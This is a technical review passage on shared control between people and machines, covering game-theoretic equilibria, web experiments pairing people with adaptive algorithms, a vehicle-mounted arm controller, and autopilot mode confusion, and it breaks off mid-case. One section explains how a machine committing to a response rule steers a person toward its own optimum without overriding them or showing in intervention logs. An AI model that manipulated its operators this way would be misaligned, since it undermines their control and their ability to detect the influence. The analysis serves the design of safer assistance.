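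In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) use receding-horizon planning, as Na and Cole did for steering, and solve a short open-loop game at each step. Limits on force and position are easy to include in such a game, but the resulting gains generally differ from those of the feedback equilibrium.

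In the scalar example with a long horizon, each party's gain is 1.22 when its partner is committed to a schedule and 1 when its partner reacts to the remaining distance. A partner committed to a schedule will not compensate if the other party pulls less, so each party pulls harder. Shortening the horizon to T seconds reduces the higher gain to 1.22 tanh(2.45T), which equals 1 when T is 0.47.

A single horizon length usually cannot match every gain in a larger system. Varga and colleagues therefore add, for each party, a cost on the state at the end of the horizon. They choose the horizon and these end costs together so that the gains come as close as possible to satisfying the coupled Riccati equations. The constrained version keeps the end costs and adds the limits to each short game.

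For games without limits, the distance between the approximate path and the equilibrium path has a proven upper bound. The bound grows with the mismatch in gains and shrinks as both systems settle faster. For the scalar game with a long horizon, the bound is at most 7 per cent of the starting distance.

The method was developed for the constrained game, but no such bound covers that game. The search for a horizon and end costs also does not enforce stability, so the designer has to check the resulting system afterwards. Varga and colleagues tested the method on numerical examples in which both cost functions were given, whereas a robot working with a person would have to estimate the person's.

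## A person and a machine that each adapt to the other

A robot that estimates a person's gain, as the observer does, tries to compute the equilibrium in advance. Two parties can also reach an equilibrium by trial and error, each adjusting to what happens without knowing the other's cost function. Which equilibrium they reach then depends on how each learns. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this by pairing people with simple learning algorithms. Changing the algorithm was enough to move the outcome from one equilibrium to another.

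### A game with a bar on a screen

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research subjects, and played in a web browser. By moving a mouse or a finger sideways, they set a number h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right. An algorithm, the "machine", set a second number m, which they could not see. The height of a bar on the screen showed their current cost, and their only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The cost behind the bar was

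c₁ = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

and the machine's cost was

c₂ = ½m² + h² − hm

Both costs have a minimum of zero. The person's cost reaches it at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's at h = 0 and m = 0, so their interests are neither identical nor exactly opposed. The person's best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best response to a fixed h is m = h. The table gives the four outcomes that matter in the experiments.

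| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

There were three experiments, with 20 different people in each.

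### How speed makes the slower party a leader

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a small step in the direction that lowered its own cost. With the cost above, the step is

new m = m − α(m − h)

so each update closes a fraction α of the gap between m and h. There were 60 updates a second. At α = 0.003 the machine needs almost four seconds to close half the gap, at α = 0.1 it needs about a tenth of a second, and at α = 1 it matches the person at the next update. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order. At the lowest rate, α = 0, the machine simply stayed at −0.2.

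Suppose the two have settled, so that m = h, and the person tries a slightly higher h. The bar changes at once, by (2/3)h + 2/15 per unit of movement. Then the machine follows, which changes the person's cost by a further (2/15)h − 22/75 per unit. If a share s of the machine's response has arrived by the time the person judges the result, the person sees a total change of

(2/3)h + 2/15 + s[(2/15)h − 22/75]

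and has no reason to move further when this is zero, which happens at

h = (11s − 5)/(25 + 5s)

When the machine adapts slowly, s is close to 0 and the person settles at −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. When it adapts quickly, s is close to 1 and the person settles at +0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. Someone who judged each movement after half a second would settle at about −0.16 when α is 0.003, at 0.06 when it is 0.03 and at 0.19 when it is 0.1. The person can lead without knowing the machine's cost function, or even that there is a second party, because the machine's best response comes so quickly that it becomes part of how the bar behaves.

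If the person considered only the immediate change in the bar, they would end up at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine was. Similarly, a slow machine does not become the leader in this experiment, because its update formula treats h as fixed. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) sets out the general case for two learning algorithms, where the slow one includes the fast one's reaction in its own gradient.

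*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) applies the argument to online platforms, which can retrain their models faster than users change their habits. It proves that, under suitable conditions, the users then lead. One of its examples is ride-hailing drivers, who cannot set fares but can log off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares, then log back on.

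The participants behaved much as the derivation predicts. Chasnov and colleagues tested the average action against both equilibria, and the average can be calculated from the two t-statistics. With the machine fixed, it was about −0.18, not significantly different from the Nash value (t = 1.3, P = 0.20) and very far from the Stackelberg value (t = −26.9). At the fastest rate, it was about 0.19, not significantly different from the Stackelberg value (t = −0.7, P = 0.49) and very far from the Nash value (t = 21.2). The person's cost at those averages is 0.144 and 0.080, as in the table. The machine's predicted cost is the same at both equilibria, so here a responsive machine lowers the person's cost without raising its own.

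In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with two-dimensional actions and 30 participants for each version. The typical action again moved from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster, and was about halfway between them at α = 0.01.

Another 30 people saw a different display, a grid of shaded dots around the cursor that showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. With this display, people's actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, and at α = 0.01 their cost went up instead of continuing to fall. In terms of the derivation, the dots show the immediate change but not the machine's response. A cockpit or dashboard display could mislead an operator in the same way if it shows the effect of an input "other things being equal"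 when the controller is about to react.

### A machine that learns how the person reacts

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, m = Lh, and changed the slope L between trials. It started from L = 1, its best response to a person whose action is fixed. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. In the second trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to the rule, and both m and h shifted. Dividing the shift in h by the shift in m gave an estimate of the person's own slope, L₁, which is how far h moves for each unit of m. The machine then adopted the rule that would minimise its cost if the person went on reacting in that way:

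L = (1 − 2L₁)/(1 − L₁)

But the person reacted differently to the new rule, so the machine had to measure the reaction again. In theory, the person's slope is −0.2 at first, which takes L to 1.17. The next round takes L to 1.26, and each further round about halves the remaining distance to 1.35. At 1.35, each party's belief about how the other would react is correct, and each reacts optimally given that belief. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

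After ten rounds, the average slopes were about 1.31 for the machine and −0.49 for the participants, and neither differed significantly from the predicted 1.35 and −0.54. The average actions, about 0.25 for the participants and 0.33 for the machine, had moved only part of the way from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the predicted one and differed significantly from both. The experiment therefore supports the theory's predictions of how the two parties react to each other better than its predictions of the actions they reach.

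The machine does worse at this equilibrium than at the start. Its predicted cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060, and the participants' results moved in the same directions. The machine chooses each new rule as the best response to the reaction it has just measured, but the person reacts differently as soon as the rule changes. A controller can therefore do worse by using an accurate model of its operator if that model leaves out how the operator will respond to being modelled.

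### A machine that commits to a rule

The third experiment corrected this. The machine again played m = Lh, but it evaluated each slope L by its own cost after the person had adapted. The two trials in a pair used slightly different slopes, and the machine then changed L in the direction of lower cost before the next pair. This reverses the roles in the argument about speed. The machine now leads because it changes its rule only between pairs of trials, while the person adapts faster, within each trial.

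Any rule of the form m = Lh keeps the outcome on a straight line through (0, 0), where the machine's cost is lowest. The person picks the point on that line where their own cost is lowest. Near (0, 0), raising h by one unit increases the person's cost by 2/15, and raising m by one unit lowers it by 22/75. These effects cancel when L = 5/11, so the person gains nothing by moving either way along the line and stays at the machine's optimum.

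This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule that links its action to the follower's. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a fixed action, which gives it much less influence over the follower. The machine's best fixed action here would be −0.08. The person would respond with −0.16, and the machine's cost would be 0.016, compared with zero under the rule. The rule works because the person cares what the machine does. If m did not affect the bar, no value of L could influence the person.

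The participants' average action moved from about 0.17 in the first round to 0.04 in the last, and the machine's average cost fell from about 0.019 to 0.004. Neither final value differed significantly from zero (P = 0.07 for both). The slope ended at about 0.53, significantly above the predicted 0.45, so the machine had not quite reached the ideal rule.

These tests are weaker than they appear. Chasnov and colleagues report a sample of 20 people, but the t-statistics, effect sizes and P-values for this experiment fit a sample of about ten. With 20 people, the difference between the participants' final action and zero would have been borderline significant. The shift away from the Stackelberg equilibrium is still clear, and it also occurred in versions with a different starting rule, other locations for the machine's optimum, or non-quadratic cost functions.

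A machine can thus move the outcome in its own favour without overriding anyone. The participants controlled the cursor throughout and responded well to the situation they faced, but the machine changed the consequences of their choices. An investigator who checked a log of interventions to see whether the controller had taken over would find nothing unusual. The harm in this game is mild. The person's cost rises from 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium to 0.096, and both parties are still better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

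The effect can be strong when the operator and controller share a control. In the static example with two targets, suppose the controller follows the rule u₂ = −(19/18)(u₁ + 1), which slightly more than cancels any departure of the operator's input from −1. The operator's best input is then −1. The operator moves the machine all the way to the controller's target, at a cost of 37, while the controller applies no force, has a cost of zero, and would look idle to an observer.

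The rule works only if the controller can apply the force the rule specifies. If the controller's input is limited to 2, the operator does better to push with 2.7 and accept the resistance, at a cost of 8.10. A limit on authority is therefore a good safeguard in the static example, but it may do nothing in the web game, where the machine needs only small movements. With m capped at 0.1 in either direction, the person's best choice would still be the machine's optimum. To prevent this kind of influence, a designer would have to examine the cost the rule is meant to minimize as well as the strength of the motor.

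Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about rules, as the machine does, although the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on indefinitely. They saw no sign of this in practice.

The same technique can also serve the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine a common cost, ½h² + ½m², which only the person could see. If the machine holds m fixed, the person's choice of h does not show which m they would prefer. So the machine alternated between holding m fixed and moving it one-for-one with h. When m moved with h, the person could improve m only by changing h, and that change showed how far m was from its best value.

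Once the machine has found the best h, its remaining error in m should halve with every round. It converged on the person's optimum without estimating the cost function, both in a test with 80 people and eight different wrong starting guesses and in three higher-dimensional versions with 20 people each. Such an algorithm can help or exploit the person, depending on the objective its designer chooses.

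### Pairs of people joined by robot handles

The web games involve no physical effort. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had people play classic games through the forces on their hands. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players sat side by side, each holding the handle of a robot, and pushed it forward to touch a wide target bar. One end of the bar stood for cooperation and the other for defection. A simulated spring resisted each player, and its stiffness depended on where along the bar both players were heading.

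The spring stiffnesses followed the prison sentences in the original story. Two cooperators each felt a resistance of 3 units, and two defectors each felt 7. When only one player defected, the defector felt none and the cooperating partner felt 10. The players did not know about this link, and neither could feel the other's spring. They were told to reach the target as easily as possible.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and all eight tended strongly towards mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium. Eight other people played both roles at once, one with each hand, and all preferred cooperation. The difference was significant (P < 0.01). People cooperate nearly half the time in the usual version of the game, which has explicit choices and payoffs, so the pairs playing the physical version followed the theory more closely.

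In a second game, two players pulled a virtual mass to a target together, and each could see the mass's position along only one axis. Both would have used less effort by pulling diagonally. Pairs tended to pull along their own axes, as the Nash equilibrium predicts, while single players using both hands tended to pull diagonally, though individuals varied considerably.

This is good evidence that people can reach a Nash equilibrium by feel, without knowing the game, but weaker evidence that they respond to what a partner does. Defecting makes a player's own spring softer whatever the partner chooses, so someone who ignored the partner and looked for the easier path would reach the same equilibrium. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium in their games is also the minimax solution, which a player can find without attending to the other's actions. The problem is harder for a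 driver whose best steering angle depends on the controller's.

Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, later asked how pairs learn to reach such equilibria. They added two versions of matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, so neither has a choice that is always best. When they reduced the movements to binary choices, several learning algorithms fitted equally well. Q-learning with an added cost for straying from average behaviour fitted the full, continuous movements better than the other algorithms did. In Q-learning, a player learns from experience what each action is worth. On this account too, people can approach an equilibrium by habit and feedback, without calculating what the partner will do.

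### Whether the results carry over to drivers and pilots

Sliding a cursor to shrink a bar differs greatly from driving. The experimenters chose the participants' cost and displayed it continuously, whereas a driver's cost is a private mix of safety, comfort and haste, and some of it becomes apparent only later. A car also has momentum, so a driver can't reverse a movement as easily as a participant could move the cursor back. The participants could repeat an action without risk, and they had no way to switch the machine off.

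Isa, Ratliff and Burden call the prescribed cost a key limitation of their experiment. They chose it because it removed any doubt about what people were trying to minimise, and this is a strength. Chasnov and colleagues knew the cost weights beforehand, so the data could have contradicted their predictions. In the steering experiments, Na and Cole had to fit the drivers' weights to the same steering that the model was meant to explain.

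Some of the gap is also narrowing. The speed effect also appeared in two dimensions. A simulation with 64 human and 128 machine dimensions showed it too, but the "human" was another algorithm, so this is weak evidence about people. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes work at the same university on neural interfaces, in which people move a cursor by contracting their forearm muscles while the interface adapts to them. Isa, Ratliff and Burden propose assisted walking as a next step, because people are known to minimise the energy they use when they walk, and researchers can measure that energy from a person's breathing.

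A real operator's costs may also change during the interaction. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* represents a person whose reward function changes as they discover what a robot can do, so the robot has to weigh the value of showing them. The formula for the bar on the screen never changes, so it can't represent this kind of adaptation. A pilot who is learning to trust or distrust an autopilot is closer to the model with a changing reward function.

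Time is probably the most serious obstacle. With Hafs and colleagues' wrist exoskeleton, estimates of people's cost weights took 15 to 20 seconds to settle. Trials in the web games lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and the machine's rule took ten rounds to develop. An emergency swerve is over much sooner, so these experiments cannot predict how a surprised driver will respond.

They are more relevant to a lane-keeping assistant that someone uses every day. If a manufacturer kept adjusting the assistant's steering rule to improve some measure of its own, such as how long drivers leave the system on, drivers would adapt to each version within a few journeys, and the manufacturer would see the results before choosing the next. This matches the third experiment, with the manufacturer as leader, and it would not require anyone to know what the drivers wanted.

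## An operated arm on an automated vehicle: design with limited information

An operator and an automated controller can conflict even when they control different parts of a machine, rather than both steering it as a driver and a lane-keeping assistant do. One example is a road-maintenance vehicle that drives itself at about walking pace while a person uses a joystick to guide a long hydraulic arm that mows verges or clears ditches. The arm hardly affects the vehicle, but the vehicle carries the arm with it when it moves sideways. The vehicle can therefore drag the tool off its line even while following its own path perfectly, and it can help the operator reach a line sooner by leaving that path at the right moment.

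To help in this way, the vehicle's controller needs to know how far the tool is from where the operator wants it. That distance is hard to measure at a roadside, where only the operator may be able to see the line of a ditch. In *Limited Information Shared Control* (2022), Varga, Inga and Hohmann of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe a controller that infers it from the operator's joystick movements. To design the controller, they first replace the game between operator and vehicle with a simpler problem that has only one cost function.

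### One cost function for two parties

A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as any party's own cost when that party alone changes its input. At the potential's minimum, no party can lower its cost by acting alone, so the minimum is a Nash equilibrium.

The static example with two targets is a potential game. Its potential is

9(u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂² − 18u₁ + 18u₂

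and the minimum is at u₁ = 9 and u₂ = −9, the equilibrium at which both parties waste effort. Between zero input and that equilibrium, the potential falls from 0 to −162, while the parties' combined cost rises from 18 to 180. A potential therefore predicts where self-interested parties will end up, but it does not measure how well off they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Varga (2023), in *Limited Information Shared Control and its Applications to Large Vehicle Manipulators*, works through by hand, the potential is lowest when both prisoners confess.

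The idea extends to an operated arm on a moving automated vehicle. Let x be the tool's sideways distance from its line, u₁ the sideways speed that the operator gives the arm, and u₂ the sideways speed of the vehicle, so that dx/dt = u₁ + u₂. As in the object-carrying example, each party's cost is the integral of 3x² plus its own squared input. Each party then has a gain of 1 at the feedback Nash equilibrium.

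Now let a single controller choose both inputs to minimise the integral of

qx² + u₁² + u₂²

If the lowest remaining cost is px², the best inputs are both −px, and p satisfies the Riccati equation q − 2p² = 0. With q = 2, both gains are 1, the same as at the equilibrium. The parties' actual costs add up to 6x² + u₁² + u₂², which would give the cooperative gains of 1.73. The two self-interested parties therefore behave like a team that gives the tool's error a third of the weight it has in that sum.

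### Games that are nearly potential games

Few differential games have an exact potential. Varga and colleagues point out that the known examples need a special structure, such as inputs that each affect only one state variable. They therefore define a near-potential differential game, whose distance from some exact potential game is below a small number Δ.

The distance depends on the Hamiltonian, which adds a party's present cost to the effect of the present motion on its future cost. For each party, it is the difference between two slopes, those of the potential's Hamiltonian and the party's own Hamiltonian with respect to that party's input. In a linear-quadratic game, the distance is small enough if

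‖BᵢᵀP − BᵢᵀPᵢ‖ · x_max < Δ

for every party i. Here Pᵢ comes from the game's coupled Riccati equations, P from the potential's single Riccati equation, and x_max is the largest size of the state. Varga and colleagues call this condition necessary and sufficient, but they prove only that it is sufficient.

Suppose the operator's cost is 8x² + u₁² and the vehicle's is 5x² + u₂². The equilibrium gains are then 2 and 1, which are also the values of P₁ and P₂. An exact potential would need a P equal to both. The compromise P = 1.5 differs from each by 0.5, and it belongs to the potential

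4.5x² + 0.75u₁² + 1.5u₂²

This potential gives gains of exactly 2 and 1, so the machine moves as it does in the original game even though the distance is not zero. The distance also depends on the scale of the cost functions. In this one-variable example, multiplying the operator's cost by 0.75 and the vehicle's by 1.5 reduces the distance to zero without changing either party's behaviour. Rescaling may not remove the distance when there are several state variables.

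For larger systems, an algorithm searches for the potential. It starts from the vehicle model, both parties' cost functions and their equilibrium gains K, and looks for matrices Q, R and P that satisfy

AᵀP + PA + Q − PBK = 0 and BᵀP = RK

These equations ensure that the gains K are optimal for a single party with state weights Q and input weights R. The algorithm favours solutions with a small distance and weights of similar size. The engineer chooses Δ beforehand and raises it if no solution exists. In the dissertation, Varga solved an example with two state variables in 0.18 seconds.

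*On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games* (Varga, 2023) derives a limit on how far the paths of the two games can diverge. The limit is proportional to Δ but grows exponentially with time, so it is of little use over a long run unless the distance keeps shrinking. A related approach requires only that the two slopes have the same sign. *Identification Methods for Ordinal Potential Differential Games* (2023) compares three ways to find such a potential. The fastest took 0.15 seconds, and the others took 28 and 212 seconds.

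### Inferring the tool's error from the joystick

The potential links the inputs to the state. At its optimum,

(PA + AᵀP + Q)x = −PBu

where u contains both parties' inputs. In the example with gains of 1, this reduces to x = −(u₁ + u₂)/2. If the operator and the vehicle each move the tool at −0.4, the tool must be 0.4 from its line. The controller has its own input and the joystick signal, so it can calculate this distance without a sensor on the arm.

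Varga and colleagues call such a weighted sum of the inputs the cooperation state. In earlier versions, engineers tuned the controller by hand, or participants adjusted the strength and quickness of the support until they liked it. The new method calculates the weights in four steps:

1. In a simulation or on a test site, where the engineer can measure everything, design a controller with full information.
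2. Find a potential for the game between this controller and a modelled operator.
3. Use the potential to calculate the weights in the cooperation state.
4. Choose the limited controller's gains so that its inputs match those of the full-information controller as closely as possible.

The design still depends on human judgement. For the full-information controller, the engineer chooses a global cost function for the whole machine, then looks for an automation cost function whose equilibrium with the modelled operator minimises the global cost. Varga set the modelled operator's weights empirically and chose global weights that prioritise the tool's accuracy over the vehicle's.

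The calculation also assumes that the operator reacts as the model predicts. In the example, if the operator's gain is k₁ instead of 1 and the vehicle responds to the estimated error with a gain of 1, the estimate settles at k₁ times the true error. A tired operator who reacts half as strongly as predicted therefore gets half as much help from the vehicle.

The controller has no line of its own for the tool to follow, so it also helps an operator who deliberately moves the tool away from its usual line, perhaps to avoid a post. This avoids one source of conflict, but it also prevents the controller from correcting an operator who is guiding the tool to the wrong place.

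### Simulations and a study with sixteen participants

Varga modeled the sideways motion with four state variables: the position and orientation errors of the arm and of the vehicle. The potential reproduced the game's motion closely when the gains were known exactly. When Varga estimated the gains from noisy measurements, the largest difference between the two games' paths grew about eighteenfold at the highest noise level.

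In a simulated drive, the average tool error was 0.14 metres with limited information and 0.16 metres with full information. The full-information design can have the larger tool error because it minimises an objective that also includes the vehicle's errors and both parties' effort. The simulated operator had a delay of 0.15 seconds but otherwise matched the operator assumed in the design, so this was an easy test.

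Sixteen students and research assistants with no experience of such machines then each tried three controllers in a simulator, in random order and without knowing which was active. They used a joystick to keep the tool on a red line with sudden steps and smoother bends, while the vehicle drove itself at 1.2 metres per second. The non-cooperative controller followed the vehicle's path and ignored the arm. The limited-information controller, unlike the full-information controller, did not receive the red line as an input.

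| Measure | Non-cooperative | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tool error (metres) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Own performance (0–10) | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Intuitiveness of support (0–10) | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Helpfulness of support (0–10) | 3.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The limited-information controller reduced the tool error by 31 per cent compared with the non-cooperative one, and participants rated it significantly higher on all three questions. Varga also tested whether it was equivalent to the full-information controller, meaning that any difference between them was smaller than a set margin. The tests showed equivalence in tool error with a margin of 0.05 metres, and in the ratings of performance and intuitiveness with a margin of two points. They narrowly failed to show equivalence in the rating of helpfulness with the same two-point margin.

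The p-value of 0.0000019 for the reduction in tool error overstates the certainty. The signed-rank test that Varga used cannot give a value below about 0.000015 with sixteen pairs, even if everyone improves, so the analysis evidently counted each person's two runs as separate observations. The reduction is still large, and the ratings support it.

The vehicle left its own path to help the arm, which may be acceptable on a wide, empty road but not beside moving traffic. Participants were responsible only for the tool, so their ratings are weak evidence about this trade-off.

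The controllers used one nominal operator model for all sixteen people. The results therefore show that the design tolerates some differences between operators, but not that it was optimal for any of them. The engineer would need to know each operator's cost function to show that.

### Different cost functions behind the same behaviour

Inverse optimal control infers a cost function from the behaviour of a single decision-maker. An inverse differential game does the same for several parties whose actions affect one another. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2022) defines the task as finding cost functions that make the observed strategies a Nash equilibrium.

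The usual method first estimates each party's gains by fitting its inputs to the state, then puts those gains into the coupled Riccati equations and solves for the weights. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) applies this method to a game with random disturbances. In the one-variable example, the operator puts weight q on error and r on effort. If both estimated gains are 1, the operator's Riccati equation reduces to q = 3r.

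The costs 3x² + u₁² and 30x² + 10u₁² therefore both fit. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) proves more generally that if one set of weights explains the strategies, infinitely many do. It also gives a test for whether any such set exists, which checks whether an error in the equations can reach zero.

Multiplying a whole cost function by ten does not change how the operator would respond to any controller, but other ambiguities matter more. Suppose operator A cares about the tool's error and the effort of moving the arm, with a cost of 3x² + u₁². Operator B sits in the cab and also dislikes the vehicle's sideways movement, with a cost of 2x² + u₁² + u₂².

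If the vehicle's gain is k₂, then u₂² equals k₂²x². B's dislike of the vehicle's movement therefore has the same effect as an extra weight of k₂² on the tool's error. The table gives each operator's best gain. In this example, the operator's cost equals that gain times the squared starting distance.

| Vehicle's gain | Operator A's gain and cost | Operator B's gain and cost | Error weight fitted to B if the model omits u₂² |
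|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 6 |

When the vehicle's gain is 1, A and B behave identically, so no amount of data from that setting can distinguish them. Doubling the gain reduces A's cost by 35 per cent and raises B's by 16 per cent. An engineer who had observed only the original setting could not tell whether stronger assistance would lower or raise the operator's cost.

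B's cost function is also the potential of the original game. An observer therefore cannot tell from this behaviour whether two self-interested parties have reached an equilibrium or a team is minimising a shared cost. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) calls two games equivalent if they have the same equilibrium feedback laws, and it seeks only an equivalent game. Such a game is enough to reproduce the observed behaviour, but not to predict how an operator will respond to a new controller.

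One answer is to keep every cost function that fits the observed behavior. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows how to find all of them for a game with noise. A designer could then look for changes that would benefit the operator under every one. The outcome would still not be certain, because a game with those cost functions may have equilibria other than the observed one.

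### When the automation joins in

Varga rejects studying the operator before switching on the assistance as a way to avoid the problem, because people adapt to shared control, and uses the nominal operator model instead. Part of that adaptation is an ordinary best response. For example, operator A's gain falls when the vehicle starts to help, as one would predict from A's unchanged cost function.

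The operator's cost function may also change, as in the experiment by Inga and colleagues. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Engineers need the cost function to design the automation, but the automation changes it.

An apparent change in an operator's preferences can also come from an incomplete model. Operator B's preferences stay the same throughout the table, but a model that omits the vehicle's movement gives B an error weight of 2 without assistance and 6 with strong assistance. Manual operation provides no data on how much B dislikes the vehicle's corrections, because the vehicle makes none. Observing an operator at several assistance settings would help distinguish a change in preferences from a term missing from the model.

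Varga proposes to keep estimating the operator's gains and cost function during operation and redesign the automation as they change. In a two-minute simulation, the operator's weight on tool error fell from 50 to 0.5 halfway through, as it might from fatigue or poor visibility. Updating the automation every second reduced the tool error to about a tenth of its level without updates. A test with a person at the joystick also showed closer tracking in the section of the drive that Varga reports, but Varga left a study large enough for statistical conclusions to future work.

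This adaptive controller needs measurements of every state variable, including the tool's error, so it loses the main advantage of the limited-information design. It also assumes that the operator behaves optimally, and Varga notes that it does not account for the natural variability of human behaviour.

Even a perfect estimate would not make the design optimal for the operator in the everyday sense, because the automation minimises the global cost function, which the engineer chooses. Varga writes that the full-information design lets people act optimally according to their own cost function, but this is true of anyone at a Nash equilibrium. The operator in the static example also acts optimally in this sense, although cooperation would give the operator a far lower cost.

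## Pilots and autopilots that change mode unnoticed

A pilot and an autopilot can agree about where the aircraft should go and still work against each other because the pilot is wrong about what the autopilot is doing. In the basic model, this is a knowledge conflict. The mistake is usually about the autopilot's mode, a state with its own goal and its own response to commands, such as climbing at a set rate or holding an altitude. Mode confusion, in which the autopilot is in a different mode from the one the pilot assumes, is a common source of automation surprises, in which an automated system behaves in a way its operator doesn't expect.

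A change of mode is a jump, so differential equations describe it poorly. Degani and Heymann write in *Pilot autopilot interaction* that logical statements make up more than 80 per cent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations make up the rest. Models of mode confusion therefore follow discrete states. Mode error also occurs outside cockpits, and *FleetScape* (2026) lists it as one of two key failures when people who supervise drones take or give up control.

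### Petri nets and hidden transitions

A Petri net is a diagram of conditions and the events that change them. Its places, drawn as circles, stand for conditions such as "the autopilot is holding altitude", and a token in a place means the condition holds. Its transitions, drawn as bars, stand for events. Arrows lead from places into transitions and from transitions to other places. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token and its event occurs. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places the transition leads to.

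In a Petri net, a transition that needs tokens from two places can represent a change that two parties make together. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, use one token for the autopilot and another for the pilot. The autopilot's token marks its actual mode, and the pilot's token marks the mode the pilot should believe it is in, given the pilot's own commands and the feedback the pilot has perceived.

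In a simple example, an autopilot has two modes, level flight and climb. A command to climb moves both the pilot's token and the autopilot's token from "level" to "climb", and a command to level off moves both back. The autopilot can also switch to climb automatically without the pilot noticing, either because the cockpit gives no sign of the change or because the pilot misses the sign. This moves only the autopilot's token to "climb".

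| Event | Autopilot's token | Pilot's token | Transitions that can fire next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Level | Level | Climb command, automatic climb |
| The pilot commands a climb | Climb | Climb | Level-off command |
| The autopilot starts a climb unnoticed | Climb | Level | None |

After the hidden change, the climb command lacks a token in the autopilot's "level" place, and the level-off command lacks one in the pilot's "climb" place. Both transitions are dead, meaning they can never fire again. A real pilot can still press the buttons. The deadlock shows only that no further change in the net fits both the autopilot's mode and the pilot's belief about it.

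Pizziol and colleagues treat the dead transition as the formal sign of conflict. A program that analyses the net can find a dead transition without being told what the places mean. The mismatch between the tokens is a more obvious sign, but somebody would first have to list every combination that counts as a mismatch. The last transition of a completed plan can't fire again either, so a dead transition indicates a conflict only where normal operation would have kept it available.

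### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a report by Everett Palmer of NASA on one of five altitude errors from that study. The MD-88's autopilot had a pitch mode, which determined how the aircraft climbed, and a separate altitude capture, which determined whether the climb would stop. If the capture was not armed, the aircraft would keep climbing indefinitely.

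1. The crew were level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute.
2. At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a pitch mode that holds airspeed. The capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically entered another pitch mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This change disarmed the capture.
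4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot returned to vertical-speed mode and abandoned the levelling-off.
5. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

In Pizziol and colleagues' Petri net of this case, the autopilot enters altitude hold at the target altitude only if there is a token in "capture armed" or "levelling off". The automatic mode change had emptied "capture armed", and the captain's turn of the wheel had emptied "levelling off", so no transition on the autopilot's side could fire when the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

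The captain's explanation was wrong, since the capture had armed and the captain had then cancelled its effect. If the captain had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, the capture would have stayed armed and only the rate of climb would have changed. The error was not due to carelessness. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide that sets out the sequence, the pilot looked at the altimeter and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode then changed before the pilot touched the wheel, and nobody can read a new display and stop a moving hand in the tenth of a second that was left.

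### The helicopter that resumed the wrong phase

The other case occurred by chance in July 2011, while the French aerospace laboratory Onera was testing the planning software of Ressac, an unmanned helicopter. The flight plan had three phases, leading to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma in turn. A safety pilot could cut off the automation with a switch at any time, but the switch sent no signal to the software.

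1. Ressac was flying itself towards alpha when it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land it.
2. On the way down, the safety pilot unintentionally flew over alpha. The software registered the waypoint and moved on to phase 2.
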